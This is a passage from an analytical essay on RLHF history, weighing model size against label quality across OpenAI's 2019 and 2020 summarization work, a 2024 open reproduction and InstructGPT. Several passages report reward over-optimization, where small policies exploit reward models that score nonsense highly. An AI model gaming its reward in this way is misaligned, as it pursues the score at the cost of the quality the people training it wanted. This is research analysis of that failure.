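Hurried labelers may not have checked the facts, or a reward model of this size may have been unable to compare a summary with a 500-token article. The experiment can't distinguish these causes, because the team tried only one model size with human labels and only one standard of labeling. The natural next test was to train the same reward model on carefully checked labels, but by 2020 OpenAI had changed both the labels and the size of the models.

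Some evidence suggests that preferences also helped GPT-2 even when it was paraphrasing. On TL;DR, the supervised model beat the first three sentences of the source in 3% of comparisons, and the version with preference fine-tuning added beat them in 25%. On news, the figure rose only from 11% to 15%. The average ROUGE score, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one, also rose from 11.9 to 12.5 on TL;DR and from 31.1 to 31.6 on news.

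ROUGE doesn't depend on the labelers' preference for copying, so this is more independent evidence of a relative gain, though a small one. Longer summaries may explain part of the gain. The tuned version tends to write more in the printed examples, and Böhm and colleagues cite evidence that longer summaries get higher ROUGE scores between 50 and 110 tokens.

### Earlier attempts with weaker models

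Researchers had trained language systems on human reactions before GPT-2, and several of those systems were much weaker. Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The summarizer that rephrased sentences got the higher rating on 75% of articles when trained with this reward, against 15% for the same system trained to maximize ROUGE. The test used only 20 articles and three raters, and the reward affected only which sentences the system selected for rewriting.

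Results in dialogue were mixed. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) reported that feedback from learned evaluators significantly improved a system's responses on both human and automatic measures. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on signals in users' replies, such as positive sentiment and laughter. The chatbots drew more of these reactions than the model they started from, but people did not rate their conversations higher. The researchers attributed this to the rewards, which left out much of what makes a conversation good.

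Two translation studies bear more directly on the question of labels. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues found no significant improvement from training on 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to translated product titles. Three bilingual annotators also rated a sample of the titles, and their scores did not correlate with the users' ratings.

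In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected ratings more carefully. They asked 16 students fluent in German and English to rate 800 translations, corrected for how harshly each student graded, and trained a reward model on the corrected ratings. Reinforcement learning then raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.0 to 28.1. The two studies used different texts and training methods, so the comparison is imperfect. But both used the same basic type of translation network, so model strength probably doesn't explain why only one set of ratings helped.

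## Whether larger models or better labels explain the 2020 summarization gains

In September 2020, a year after GPT-2 produced summaries by copying text, Stiennon and colleagues reported that training on human preferences had produced summaries better than human-written ones. Either larger models or better labels could explain that result, but some of their smaller measurements and a 2024 reproduction with open models are more useful for telling which.

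### A small tuned model beat a large supervised one

The team tuned two models from the GPT-3 family, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written. They preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary 61% of the time. When the summary came from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, they preferred it 43% of the time.

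Labelers preferred the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, but the model's summaries were longer, and labelers tended to like longer ones. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicts the winner from who or what wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the win rate to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the tuned and supervised models of this size. A similar correction would leave the smaller tuned model with a win rate of roughly 56%, still ahead of the human-written summaries.

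The team also tested the models on news articles, which they had not seen during fine-tuning. Labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7.

| Trained on Reddit summaries | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.26 | 4.41 | 0.15 |
| Supervised, then preferences | 4.86 | 5.25 | 0.39 |
| Gain from preferences | 0.60 | 0.84 | |

Making the supervised model five times larger raised its rating by 0.15 points, and preference fine-tuning raised the small model's rating by four times as much. By the team's estimates of how much 100 extra characters add to a rating, longer summaries account for between a fifth and three-fifths of the gain from preferences. The rest of that gain is still larger than the gain from size. But the larger model gained more from preference fine-tuning than the small one did, so capability helped as well.

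The supervised models could have been stronger. They were trained on summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, while the tuned models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. In a fairer test, the labelers would have spent the same number of hours writing excellent summaries to train a supervised model, but Stiennon and colleagues thought this would cost too much. We therefore don't know whether comparisons work better than equally good demonstrations, but a 2019 team could have collected either kind of data.

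### Good summaries were already within reach

A simpler experiment gives some idea of what the supervised 1.3-billion-parameter model could write before reinforcement learning. For each post, the team drew N summaries from this model, scored them with the reward model and kept the best. This "best-of-N" procedure doesn't train the policy, but when it reached the same average reward as a PPO policy, labelers judged the two sets of summaries to be similar in quality.

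Choosing the best of N summaries gives a KL divergence from the supervised model of ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 64, that is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The small model therefore already wrote better summaries some of the time, and the reward model could identify them. Reinforcement learning should work well under these conditions.

Optimizing a policy against the reward model improves summaries only up to a point. Using an earlier version of the reward model, the team trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare their output with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the predicted quality kept rising while labelers' actual preferences fell, a problem called over-optimization.

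The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy diverged from its supervised starting point by 18 nats, and the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy by 14. One over-optimized policy diverged by 250. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 nats makes each chosen token only about 1.5 times as probable as before, although the summary as a whole becomes about 66 million times as probable. A team that let a policy drift much further could easily conclude that the model was too weak to benefit from preference fine-tuning, when the problem was over-optimization.

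### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The table compares the TL;DR experiments of Ziegler and colleagues with those of 2020.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy, started from base GPT-2 | Same size as the policy, started from a supervised model |
| Pretraining text | WebText, GPT-2's collection of web pages | WebText, Common Crawl, books and Wikipedia, for 200–300 billion tokens |
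| Start of reinforcement learning | Base GPT-2, with a supervised start as a variant | Supervised model |
| Timing of labels | Online, during training | Large batches between training runs |
| Labeler's choice | Best of four summaries | Better of two, with a 9-point confidence scale |
| Number of labels | 60,000 | About 65,000 |
| Labelers | Scale AI workers with written instructions and about 100 examples | Workers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, screened and trained by the researchers |
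| Value network | Shared parameters with the policy | Separate from the policy |
| Reddit data | TL;DR, about 3 million posts | 123,169 posts with summaries, after filtering |
| Summary length | Up to 75 tokens | Up to 48 tokens |
| PPO rounds | 2 million | 1 million |

The number of labels can't explain the improvement. The 2020 work used less than a tenth more labels than the 2019 work, and each label contained less information because labelers chose between two summaries instead of among four.

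The value network is one of the few changes that Stiennon and colleagues tested separately. PPO compares each summary's reward with an expected reward, which the value network estimates. In 2019 this network shared parameters with the policy, so training it could also damage the policy's ability to write. Stiennon and colleagues tried both designs and found that separate networks reached clearly higher rewards. This gain came from method alone, though they did not report how much it improved labelers' ratings of the summaries.

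The team had already tried starting from a supervised model in 2019, but the labelers preferred the version that skipped this step and copied text from the source. Their poor labels therefore also misled the team about which training method to use.

Filtering removed many of the worst human-written summaries, including any shorter than 24 tokens. On average, the reward model scored the removed summaries more than 0.5 points lower than the remaining ones, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 against a removed summary in a comparison with a typical remaining one. The supervised model therefore had better examples to imitate, so the tuned policy started from a better model.

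After having trouble with online labeling, the 2019 team itself proposed labeling in batches. It therefore knew at least part of the remedy before it had results from larger models.

### Labelers who agreed with the researchers

Most of the new effort went into the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, then wrote instructions based on their disagreements. During paid training, they explained some of their own choices to new labelers, and they kept only the labelers who were fast and accurate enough. Before reading a post, each labeler wrote down what they understood from the summaries, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

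Labelers agreed with researchers on TL;DR summaries 46% of the time in 2019 and 77% of the time in 2020. The difference exaggerates the improvement because labelers chose among four summaries in 2019, where random guessing gives 25% agreement, and between two in 2020, where it gives 50%.

A rough correction is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

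corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

| | 2019, four-way | 2020, two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 60%, corrected 47% | 73%, corrected 46% |
| Labelers with researchers | 46%, corrected 28% | 77%, corrected 54% |

After the correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both years, which suggests that the tasks were similarly difficult. Labelers fell well short of that level of agreement in 2019 but matched it within the margin of error in 2020.

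The figures aren't fully comparable even after the correction. The 2020 calculation left out cases in which either person was indifferent, and the 77% figure covers only pairs of summaries from the supervised 1.3-billion-parameter model. For all the training labels, the estimate is 73%, or 46% after correction, which is still far above 28%.

A change in what labelers rewarded may matter more than higher agreement. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, unlike a shared habit of choosing copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues found that the reward model did not improve when they removed low-confidence labels or labels from people who agreed less often with the researchers. This suggests that the remaining mistakes were mostly random.

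Labelers' preference for copied text seems to have disappeared by 2020. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The 2020 reward models, trained on the new labels, scored the human-written summary higher in 63% of cases at 1.3 billion parameters and 56% at 6.7 billion. Better human-written summaries explain some of this reversal, but larger models don't, because the larger reward model favored the human-written summaries less often.

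The 2019 labelers may not have been as careless with news as they seemed, so the earlier judgment that they were wrong is much better supported for Reddit posts. The new labelers also rated the first three sentences of news articles above the human-written summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was especially strong and found the labelers' reasons sensible. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article.

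Preference fine-tuning made the smaller model copy more and the larger model copy less. The researchers measured copying by counting the pairs of neighboring words that a summary shares, in order, with the post. This overlap rose from 49.0% to 53.3% at 1.3 billion parameters and fell from 48.9% to 46.0% at 6.7 billion. The same split appeared when the models summarized news. This is some evidence that a weaker model still relies more on copying even with good labels, though the effect is small compared with the wholesale copying seen in 2019.

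### What a larger reward model is worth

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and checked how often each model predicted the labeler's choice on new pairs. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

For a change from N₁ to N₂ parameters and from D₁ to D₂ comparisons, this gives

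gain in accuracy ≈ 1.8 × log₂(N₂/N₁) + 1.1 × log₂(D₂/D₁).

Going from GPT-2's 774 million parameters to 1.3 billion, the size of the smallest 2020 model, is 0.75 doublings and is worth about 1.3 points. A team would get about the same gain from 2.3 times as many labels. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion is 3.1 doublings and is worth about 5.6 points, which would take roughly 34 times as many labels, or about 2 million instead of 60,000. More labels of the same kind are therefore a reasonable substitute for the smaller increase in model size, but a poor one for the larger increase.

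A gain of 1.3 points looks far too small to turn the copying of 2019 into the success of 2020. The rule is a rough guide for several reasons, though:

- It comes from models with GPT-3-style pretraining. GPT-2 had seen a narrower range of text, so a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 may make a worse reward model than the rule implies.
- Accuracy on pairs of summaries is not the same as the quality of the summaries a policy learns to write. A small improvement could matter a lot if it removes an error that the policy would otherwise exploit.
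- The sweep covers only the reward model, and a larger policy also writes better summaries.
- Gains can't continue at the same rate forever. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already close to the accuracy of a single person.

The rule also assumes labels of the same quality, so this sweep can't be used to calculate how much the better labels helped.

The win rates allow another rough estimate, which includes the policy. The tuned models won 61% and about 70% of comparisons, a gap of about 9 points over 2.4 doublings in size. If the same trend held for smaller models, a tuned 774-million-parameter model would win about 58%. This estimate relies on only two data points and assumes the newer pretraining, but it suggests that being larger than GPT-2 was not the main reason for the smallest 2020 model's success.

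The team could easily have checked whether larger models or better labels explain the gains. Its first supervised model had 750 million parameters, slightly fewer than the GPT-2 model from 2019, and that model's summaries appeared in about 10,800 of the comparisons. But the team used reinforcement learning only on models with at least 1.3 billion parameters.

The 2019 experiment left open whether a model of about this size can distinguish a true paraphrase from a false one, and the reward models' results help answer that. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the larger one. A fairly small model trained on good labels could therefore detect at least this kind of error, though it is less certain that it could catch subtler ones.

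### The same labels at three model sizes

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2020 experiment in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using the open Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. They used OpenAI's published summaries and comparisons, and trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with the same settings, so size was the only planned difference. They trained each size four times with different random seeds, which OpenAI had not done for its final policies.

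GPT-3.5, rather than a person, judged each summary against the human-written one, with the two shown in random order to avoid favoring whichever came first.

| Pythia model | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | About 40% | Under 20% in two over-optimized runs |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% | Higher than OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model |
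| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% | Nearly 80% in the best run |

Overall, PPO gave higher win rates than supervised fine-tuning, and win rates rose with model size. The PPO summaries were also longer, but at 6.9 billion parameters they beat the supervised ones at every length. GPT-3.5 may rate long summaries higher than people do, so the 80% win rate it gave is not comparable with the 70% that OpenAI's labelers gave.

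The scaling rule predicts accuracy gains of 2.7 points from 1 to 2.8 billion parameters and 2.3 points from 2.8 to 6.9 billion. The actual gains were 4.1 and 2.0 points. The rule is about right overall but underestimates how much accuracy is lost by using the smallest model, which is a reason to be cautious about extending it down to GPT-2.

In the two failed 1-billion-parameter runs, the policies learned to exploit a reward model that gave high scores to nonsense. They moved about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, compared with 18 for OpenAI's policy of similar size, and started writing whole sentences without spaces between the words. The failures are not evidence of a size threshold, because a policy too weak to learn would have failed to increase its reward. PPO raised the reward further in these two runs than in the others.

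A better reward model, a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping might have prevented this. Huang and colleagues deliberately used the same learning rate at every size, whereas OpenAI had adjusted it for each. Their policy and reward model were also always the same size, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a 1-billion-parameter policy would have done well with a larger reward model. OpenAI's smallest policy of 2022 did have a reward model larger than itself.

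Using GPT-3.5 as the judge also makes the smallest model look worse. Its reward model predicted human choices better than chance but agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, so PPO was training the policy toward preferences that partly conflicted with the judge's. Between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on human choices rose fairly smoothly while agreement with GPT-3.5 jumped from 40% to 73%, so the improvement can look gradual or like a sharp threshold depending on the judge.

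One of the printed examples illustrates what a successful 1-billion-parameter run could and couldn't do. A Reddit user describes taking revenge on his mother, whose loud television had woken him, by playing music until the walls shook. The supervised model's summary badly muddled the story, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored it −3.99. The PPO summary covered much more of the story and scored 1.33, almost the same as the human-written summary's 1.34, but it wrongly blamed the mother for shaking the walls. The tuned model had clearly improved by the reward model's standard, but it still made the kind of mistake GPT-2 made in 2019, and the larger reward model didn't penalize that mistake enough to matter.

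Huang and colleagues also found that most of the tuned models' words were already the ones the base model rated most likely, given the text so far. The main changes came at the beginning and end of the summary. They take this as arguable evidence that the ability to summarize comes mostly from pretraining. That supports the view that the base model matters, but the opening of a summary can affect everything after it, so a base model that is able to summarize will still fail to do so if it never starts a summary well.

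The reproduction depended on many small decisions, and Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 of them. For example, many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training then ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model's score is meaningful only at that marker, so the team gave any summary without one a fixed score of −1. They describe their work as the first open reproduction of the 2020 scaling results, and it came almost four years later. By then, base models of this size were freely available and OpenAI had published the labels, so a lack of capable models can't explain the delay.

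## What it shows that a 1.3B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3

The 2020 experiments covered a single task. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported results from tuning models on almost anything that customers asked of OpenAI's models through its paid API. They trained the tuned models, called InstructGPT, at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

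The result suggests that preference fine-tuning did not have to wait for GPT-3-scale models, because the 1.3B InstructGPT had fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2. It doesn't settle the question, though, because it compares a tuned model with an untuned one, and the small model had some help from larger ones.

### What the labelers compared

The test used about 3,200 prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. In the team's collection of customer prompts, about 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for a summary. The team compared five versions of the model:

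- the untuned GPT-3 model
- the same model with a few-shot prefix, a block of worked examples placed before the request to put it in the mood for following instructions
- the SFT model, trained on the contractors' demonstrations
- the PPO model, trained further against the reward model
- the PPO-ptx model, which also kept practicing ordinary text prediction during reinforcement learning, and which the name InstructGPT usually refers to

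Labelers liked the untuned model least, then the prompted one, then SFT, then PPO. Adding the text prediction made little difference to their preferences.

The chart behind the 1.3B claim plots how often each model beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, so the claim appears to rest on a shared opponent rather than a direct comparison between the 1.3B InstructGPT and the 175B GPT-3. The team did compare models directly at 175 billion parameters, where InstructGPT won 85% of the time (±3 points) against plain GPT-3 and 71% (±4) against GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix.

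### How much came from demonstrations and how much from preferences

InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT baseline 73.4% of the time (±2), so we can roughly divide the gain at that size between the two stages of training. In the reward model's formula, the log-odds for successive steps add up. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 is 1.74 in log-odds and its 73.4% win rate over SFT is 1.02, which leaves 0.72 for the step from plain GPT-3 to SFT. By this estimate, training on demonstrations accounts for about two-fifths of the gain and the later training on preferences for about three-fifths.

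The split is uncertain because win rates don't add up as neatly as the method assumes. The same method predicts that InstructGPT would beat one of the other tuned models in the study 87% of the time, but it actually won 78%. An even split, or one that favors demonstrations, would fit the data about as well. The SFT baseline also benefited somewhat from the preference data, because the team used the reward model to choose which SFT model to keep.

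The few-shot prefix did surprisingly well. InstructGPT's win rates against the prompted GPT-3 and against the SFT model, 71% and 73.4%, are the same within the margin of error, although the team ranks SFT higher. A few examples in the prompt may have achieved much of what 13,000 demonstrations did. Two authors spent only an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

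Scores on automatic tests give some idea of what each stage did for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In one test, the model has to label snippets of text, such as film reviews, as positive or negative. Another, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

| 1.3-billion-parameter model | Sentiment labels correct, no examples given | TruthfulQA answers that were true | True and informative |
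|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 31.2% | 19.3% |
| SFT | 87.3% | 32.4% | 26.7% |
| PPO | 81.7% | 54.6% | 52.4% |
| PPO-ptx | 81.2% | 29.7% | 28.5% |

On sentiment, demonstrations produced the whole gain, and reinforcement learning then reduced it slightly. The untuned model could already do the task, since it scored 84.2% with 15 worked examples in the prompt. Tuning mostly removed the need for those examples. We would expect this from the formula for the ideal policy when a small model has the ability but seldom shows it without examples.

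On TruthfulQA, most of the improvement came with PPO but nearly vanished in the PPO-ptx model. The automatic scoring probably exaggerated the PPO models' gains, as Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues, who thank them for it. When people scored the answers, the tuned models were still somewhat more truthful than the untuned ones, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than the untuned model of the same size.

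### Why the smallest model became less truthful

The exception is at least partly due to how PPO-ptx works, since the PPO row of the table shows that the version without the extra text prediction improved. That makes it less likely that a small model can learn to please labelers but can't learn to tell the truth.

The team introduced PPO-ptx because plain PPO made the models worse at several standard tests, which is the alignment tax. PPO-ptx maximizes

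average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(t),

where R is the penalized reward from before, t is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, and γ is a weight, set to 27.8. The second term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. The team used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time.

The team tried a simpler fix, a heavier KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even a weight of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore performance on two reading-comprehension tests, and it cut the reward sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly preserve skills that those prompts never exercise.

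Training on web text also pulls a model back toward what people write on the web, including their misconceptions. By the automatic scores, this lowered truthfulness by 25 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and by only about 4 in the 175-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the small model has less capacity to learn from both the web text and the labelers' preferences. A customer who cared about truth had reason to hesitate over the small InstructGPT, however much labelers liked it. The labelers had put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training, and the team asked them to reverse that order only for the final evaluations.

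### A helpful small model against an unhelpful large one

GPT-3 often lost because it did not attempt the task. Given an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. Given a definition of "serendipity" and a request to use the word in a sentence, it wrote three new definitions, each followed by the same request. A much smaller model can beat answers like these without having more knowledge than GPT-3.

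On tests where the format of the answer is clearer, GPT-3 stayed well ahead.

| Test, no examples given | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag, accuracy) | 55% | 78% |
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2, F1 score) | 45 | 64 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage (DROP, F1 score) | 15 | 28 |
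| Translation from French to English (BLEU score) | 26 | 39 |
| Sentiment labels (accuracy) | 81% | 90% |

The untuned 1.3-billion-parameter model had also scored 55% on HellaSwag, so tuning had not made it noticeably better at choosing continuations. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the procedure has little capacity to teach new ones. By that account, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was already able to help with many everyday requests before tuning, but people had not been seeing that ability.

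The choice of prompts could also have favored InstructGPT. Most test prompts came from customers who were using an early InstructGPT model, so they were written as plain instructions. GPT-3 users had learned to write prompts differently, such as the first lines of an essay, or a list of tweets labeled by sentiment with the last label left blank. Ouyang and colleagues also evaluated the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. So the unfamiliar style of the prompts can't be the main reason GPT-3 lost.

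Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained them. The team also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the remaining group's choices, against 72.4% for the labelers whose data they were trained on. This was much better than in 2019, when labelers rewarded a habit that the researchers disliked.

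Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prefix makes the comparison fairer, and Ouyang and colleagues say the 1.3-billion-parameter model still won. A better prompt might have narrowed or closed the gap, but customers would have had to find it, whereas they could simply ask the tuned model for what they wanted.

### What the result does to the threshold claim

This result makes it hard to defend a threshold at 175 billion parameters, at least for relative gains. The small model improved on a broad mix of requests, which answers the objection that earlier successes involved only style or summaries. The result also suggests that Amodei can't have been referring to the gap between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters when he said models weren't smart enough, unless he meant that the small models weren't yet good enough to be worth using.

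The result is much weaker evidence about GPT-2, because the 1.3B model was pretrained on the GPT-3 family's broader text. OpenAI didn't report running the 2022 recipe on GPT-2, so we can't separate the effect of better pretraining text from that of better tuning.

Training the 1.3B model also relied on two larger models, a 6B reward model and a 6B value network. The team used the same reward model and the same size of value network for the larger policies, partly to save computation and partly to make the policies easier to compare. Reward models with 175B parameters were less stable in training, and in early trials the 6B ones led to equally strong policies.

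By the scaling rule from the 2020 summarization work, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model would have been about 4 points less accurate than the larger one InstructGPT used. Making up the difference with labels alone would take about 15 times as many. The rule comes from a narrower task, so the loss might be greater for a reward model that had to judge poems, emails and answers about code. Policies trained with reward models this small have had mixed results. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer did well in 2020 with a reward model its own size, but the policies in two of the 1-billion-parameter runs in the 2024 reproduction learned to exploit theirs.

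Even if the larger reward model was essential, the whole system would have needed a model of only around 6 billion parameters, about a twenty-sixth of GPT-3's size. A cluster of 1,000 V100s could have pretrained a model of that size in days.

The 1.3B model may also have benefited from larger models through the comparison data. Labelers mostly ranked outputs from SFT models, and if some of those came from the largest one, the reward model could learn from better answers than a small policy would write.

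### Whether the prompts depended on GPT-3

The dependence on customers is harder to judge. OpenAI had customers because people found GPT-3 interesting enough to sign up, and a company selling access to GPT-2 might have had few.

But contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for the demonstrations. That count somewhat overstates their contribution, because the team often made several training examples from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. Contractors also wrote 6,623 of the prompts used to train the reward model. With four to nine ranked answers each, those prompts alone would give between about 40,000 and 240,000 pairs before the team dropped ties. The 2020 summarization work needed only about 65,000 comparisons, but it covered a single task, and pairs from the same ranking contain overlapping information.

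The order of events also suggests that a team could have started without customers. OpenAI trained the January 2021 beta model on prompts and demonstrations written by contractors, and customers submitted the later prompts to that model. To replace the 31,144 customer prompts used in the reinforcement-learning stage, 40 contractors would have had to write about 780 prompts each, but no answers or rankings.

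The contractors would have lacked a good idea of what people want. Some of their prompts followed use cases that people had described when applying for access to the API, so even this "customer-free" data drew on demand for GPT-3. A team in 2019 would have had to guess, or ask people what they would do with a capable assistant. Its guesses would probably have been worse, but I see no reason to think it needed a 175-billion-parameter model to make them.

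### The wrong data at the right size

Another comparison in the same study gives the clearest evidence that missing knowledge could hold back even a very large model. At the time, the obvious way to teach a model to follow instructions was to rephrase examples from public language-task datasets as instructions. FLAN and T0 were existing collections of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

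| 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 tuned on | Win rate against the SFT model | Share of contests InstructGPT won against it |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 29.8% (±2) | 78% (±4) |
| T0 | 26.8% (±2) | 79% (±4) |

The paper calls these models slightly worse than the SFT baseline, but they lost more than 70% of their comparisons with it. They were about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix. All the models started from the same base model, and the collections used to fine-tune the losing ones contained nearly 80 times as many examples as the baseline's 13,000 demonstrations.

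More training on the public data would probably not have helped, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. The public datasets didn't match what customers wanted because they favor tasks with answers that a program can check, such as classification and short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

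This comparison favored the SFT model. Its demonstrations came from contractors whom OpenAI had briefed on what its customers wanted, the test prompts came from such customers, and OpenAI picked the best FLAN and T0 models with a reward model trained on its own labelers' choices. On a test made of public datasets, the ranking might well reverse. But a general assistant has to do well on the requests people actually make, and for that purpose a small set of demonstrations written with those requests in mind was more useful than a million examples from FLAN or T0.

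Some mistakes by the largest InstructGPT model also seem to come from its training data. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed things it might depend on. The team suspects that labelers had learned to reward humility and that the reward model learned this preference from their labels. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The team attributes this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. Both explanations are plausible guesses, and a larger model trained on the same labels could easily have had the same faults.

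So a team with GPT-3 and the standard data of the time would have got little more than a good prompt could provide. This strongly supports the view that methods were missing. It doesn't show that the right data would have been enough for a much weaker model, because the comparison included only 175-billion-parameter models.

The evidence for generalization has the same limit. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or explain a piece of code, though over 96% of its tuning data was in English and little of it was code. The examples all come from the 175-billion-parameter model, and the team did not measure this ability systematically. The examples fit Schulman's point that strong models need less data for each new skill, but they don't show whether the small InstructGPT would have handled requests unlike those it had trained on as well.

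### The price of tuning

Ouyang and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.

| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

These are small shares of a very large amount of compute. The PPO-ptx run on the 175B model took about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, more than twice what it takes to pretrain the 1.3B model from scratch. A group that had only enough compute to pretrain the small model could not have tuned the large one, even if it had been given the pretrained weights.

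Tuning the small model takes far less compute. If the compute for PPO-ptx falls in proportion to the size of the policy, the 1.3-billion-parameter run would take about 0.45 petaflop/s-days, or 11 days on a single V100 at the speed assumed earlier. The 6-billion-parameter reward model and value network would add to that, as would failed runs.

Another way to express the benefit is as a compute-equivalent gain, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extra training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques surveyed in the paper had a gain of more than 5 times, and some more than 20 times. By this measure, the 1.3B InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 would imply a gain of more than 130 times, because pretraining GPT-3 took about 130 times as much compute as pretraining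 the smaller model.

This comparison is easy to misread because extra pretraining does little to make an untuned model answer a request instead of continuing it. Almost any technique that fixes this will therefore look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. On the HellaSwag test, where both models only had to pick a continuation, the same tuning made almost no difference.

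## Whether the benefit grows with model size

The InstructGPT comparison can't show how the benefit of tuning changes with model size, because it was between a small tuned model and a large untuned one. Experiments that tune several sizes in the same way are better evidence. They can show whether the benefit appears only above a certain size, steadily rises or falls with size, or does neither.

### Human ratings rose by a similar amount at different sizes

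Anthropic ran two broad comparisons on the same series of seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues tried a simpler method than reinforcement learning. They began each request with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, that showed the model how a polite, helpful and accurate assistant replies. Contractors chatted with the five largest models and chose the better of two replies about 6,000 times in total. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are chess ratings in which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

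The prompted models' score rose by about the same number of points with each doubling in size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were equally good, and attribute the similar scores to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. The scores measure the quality of the prompted models, so they can't show whether the benefit of prompting grows with size. The team did not test models without any prompt, which would rarely have kept to the format of a dialogue.

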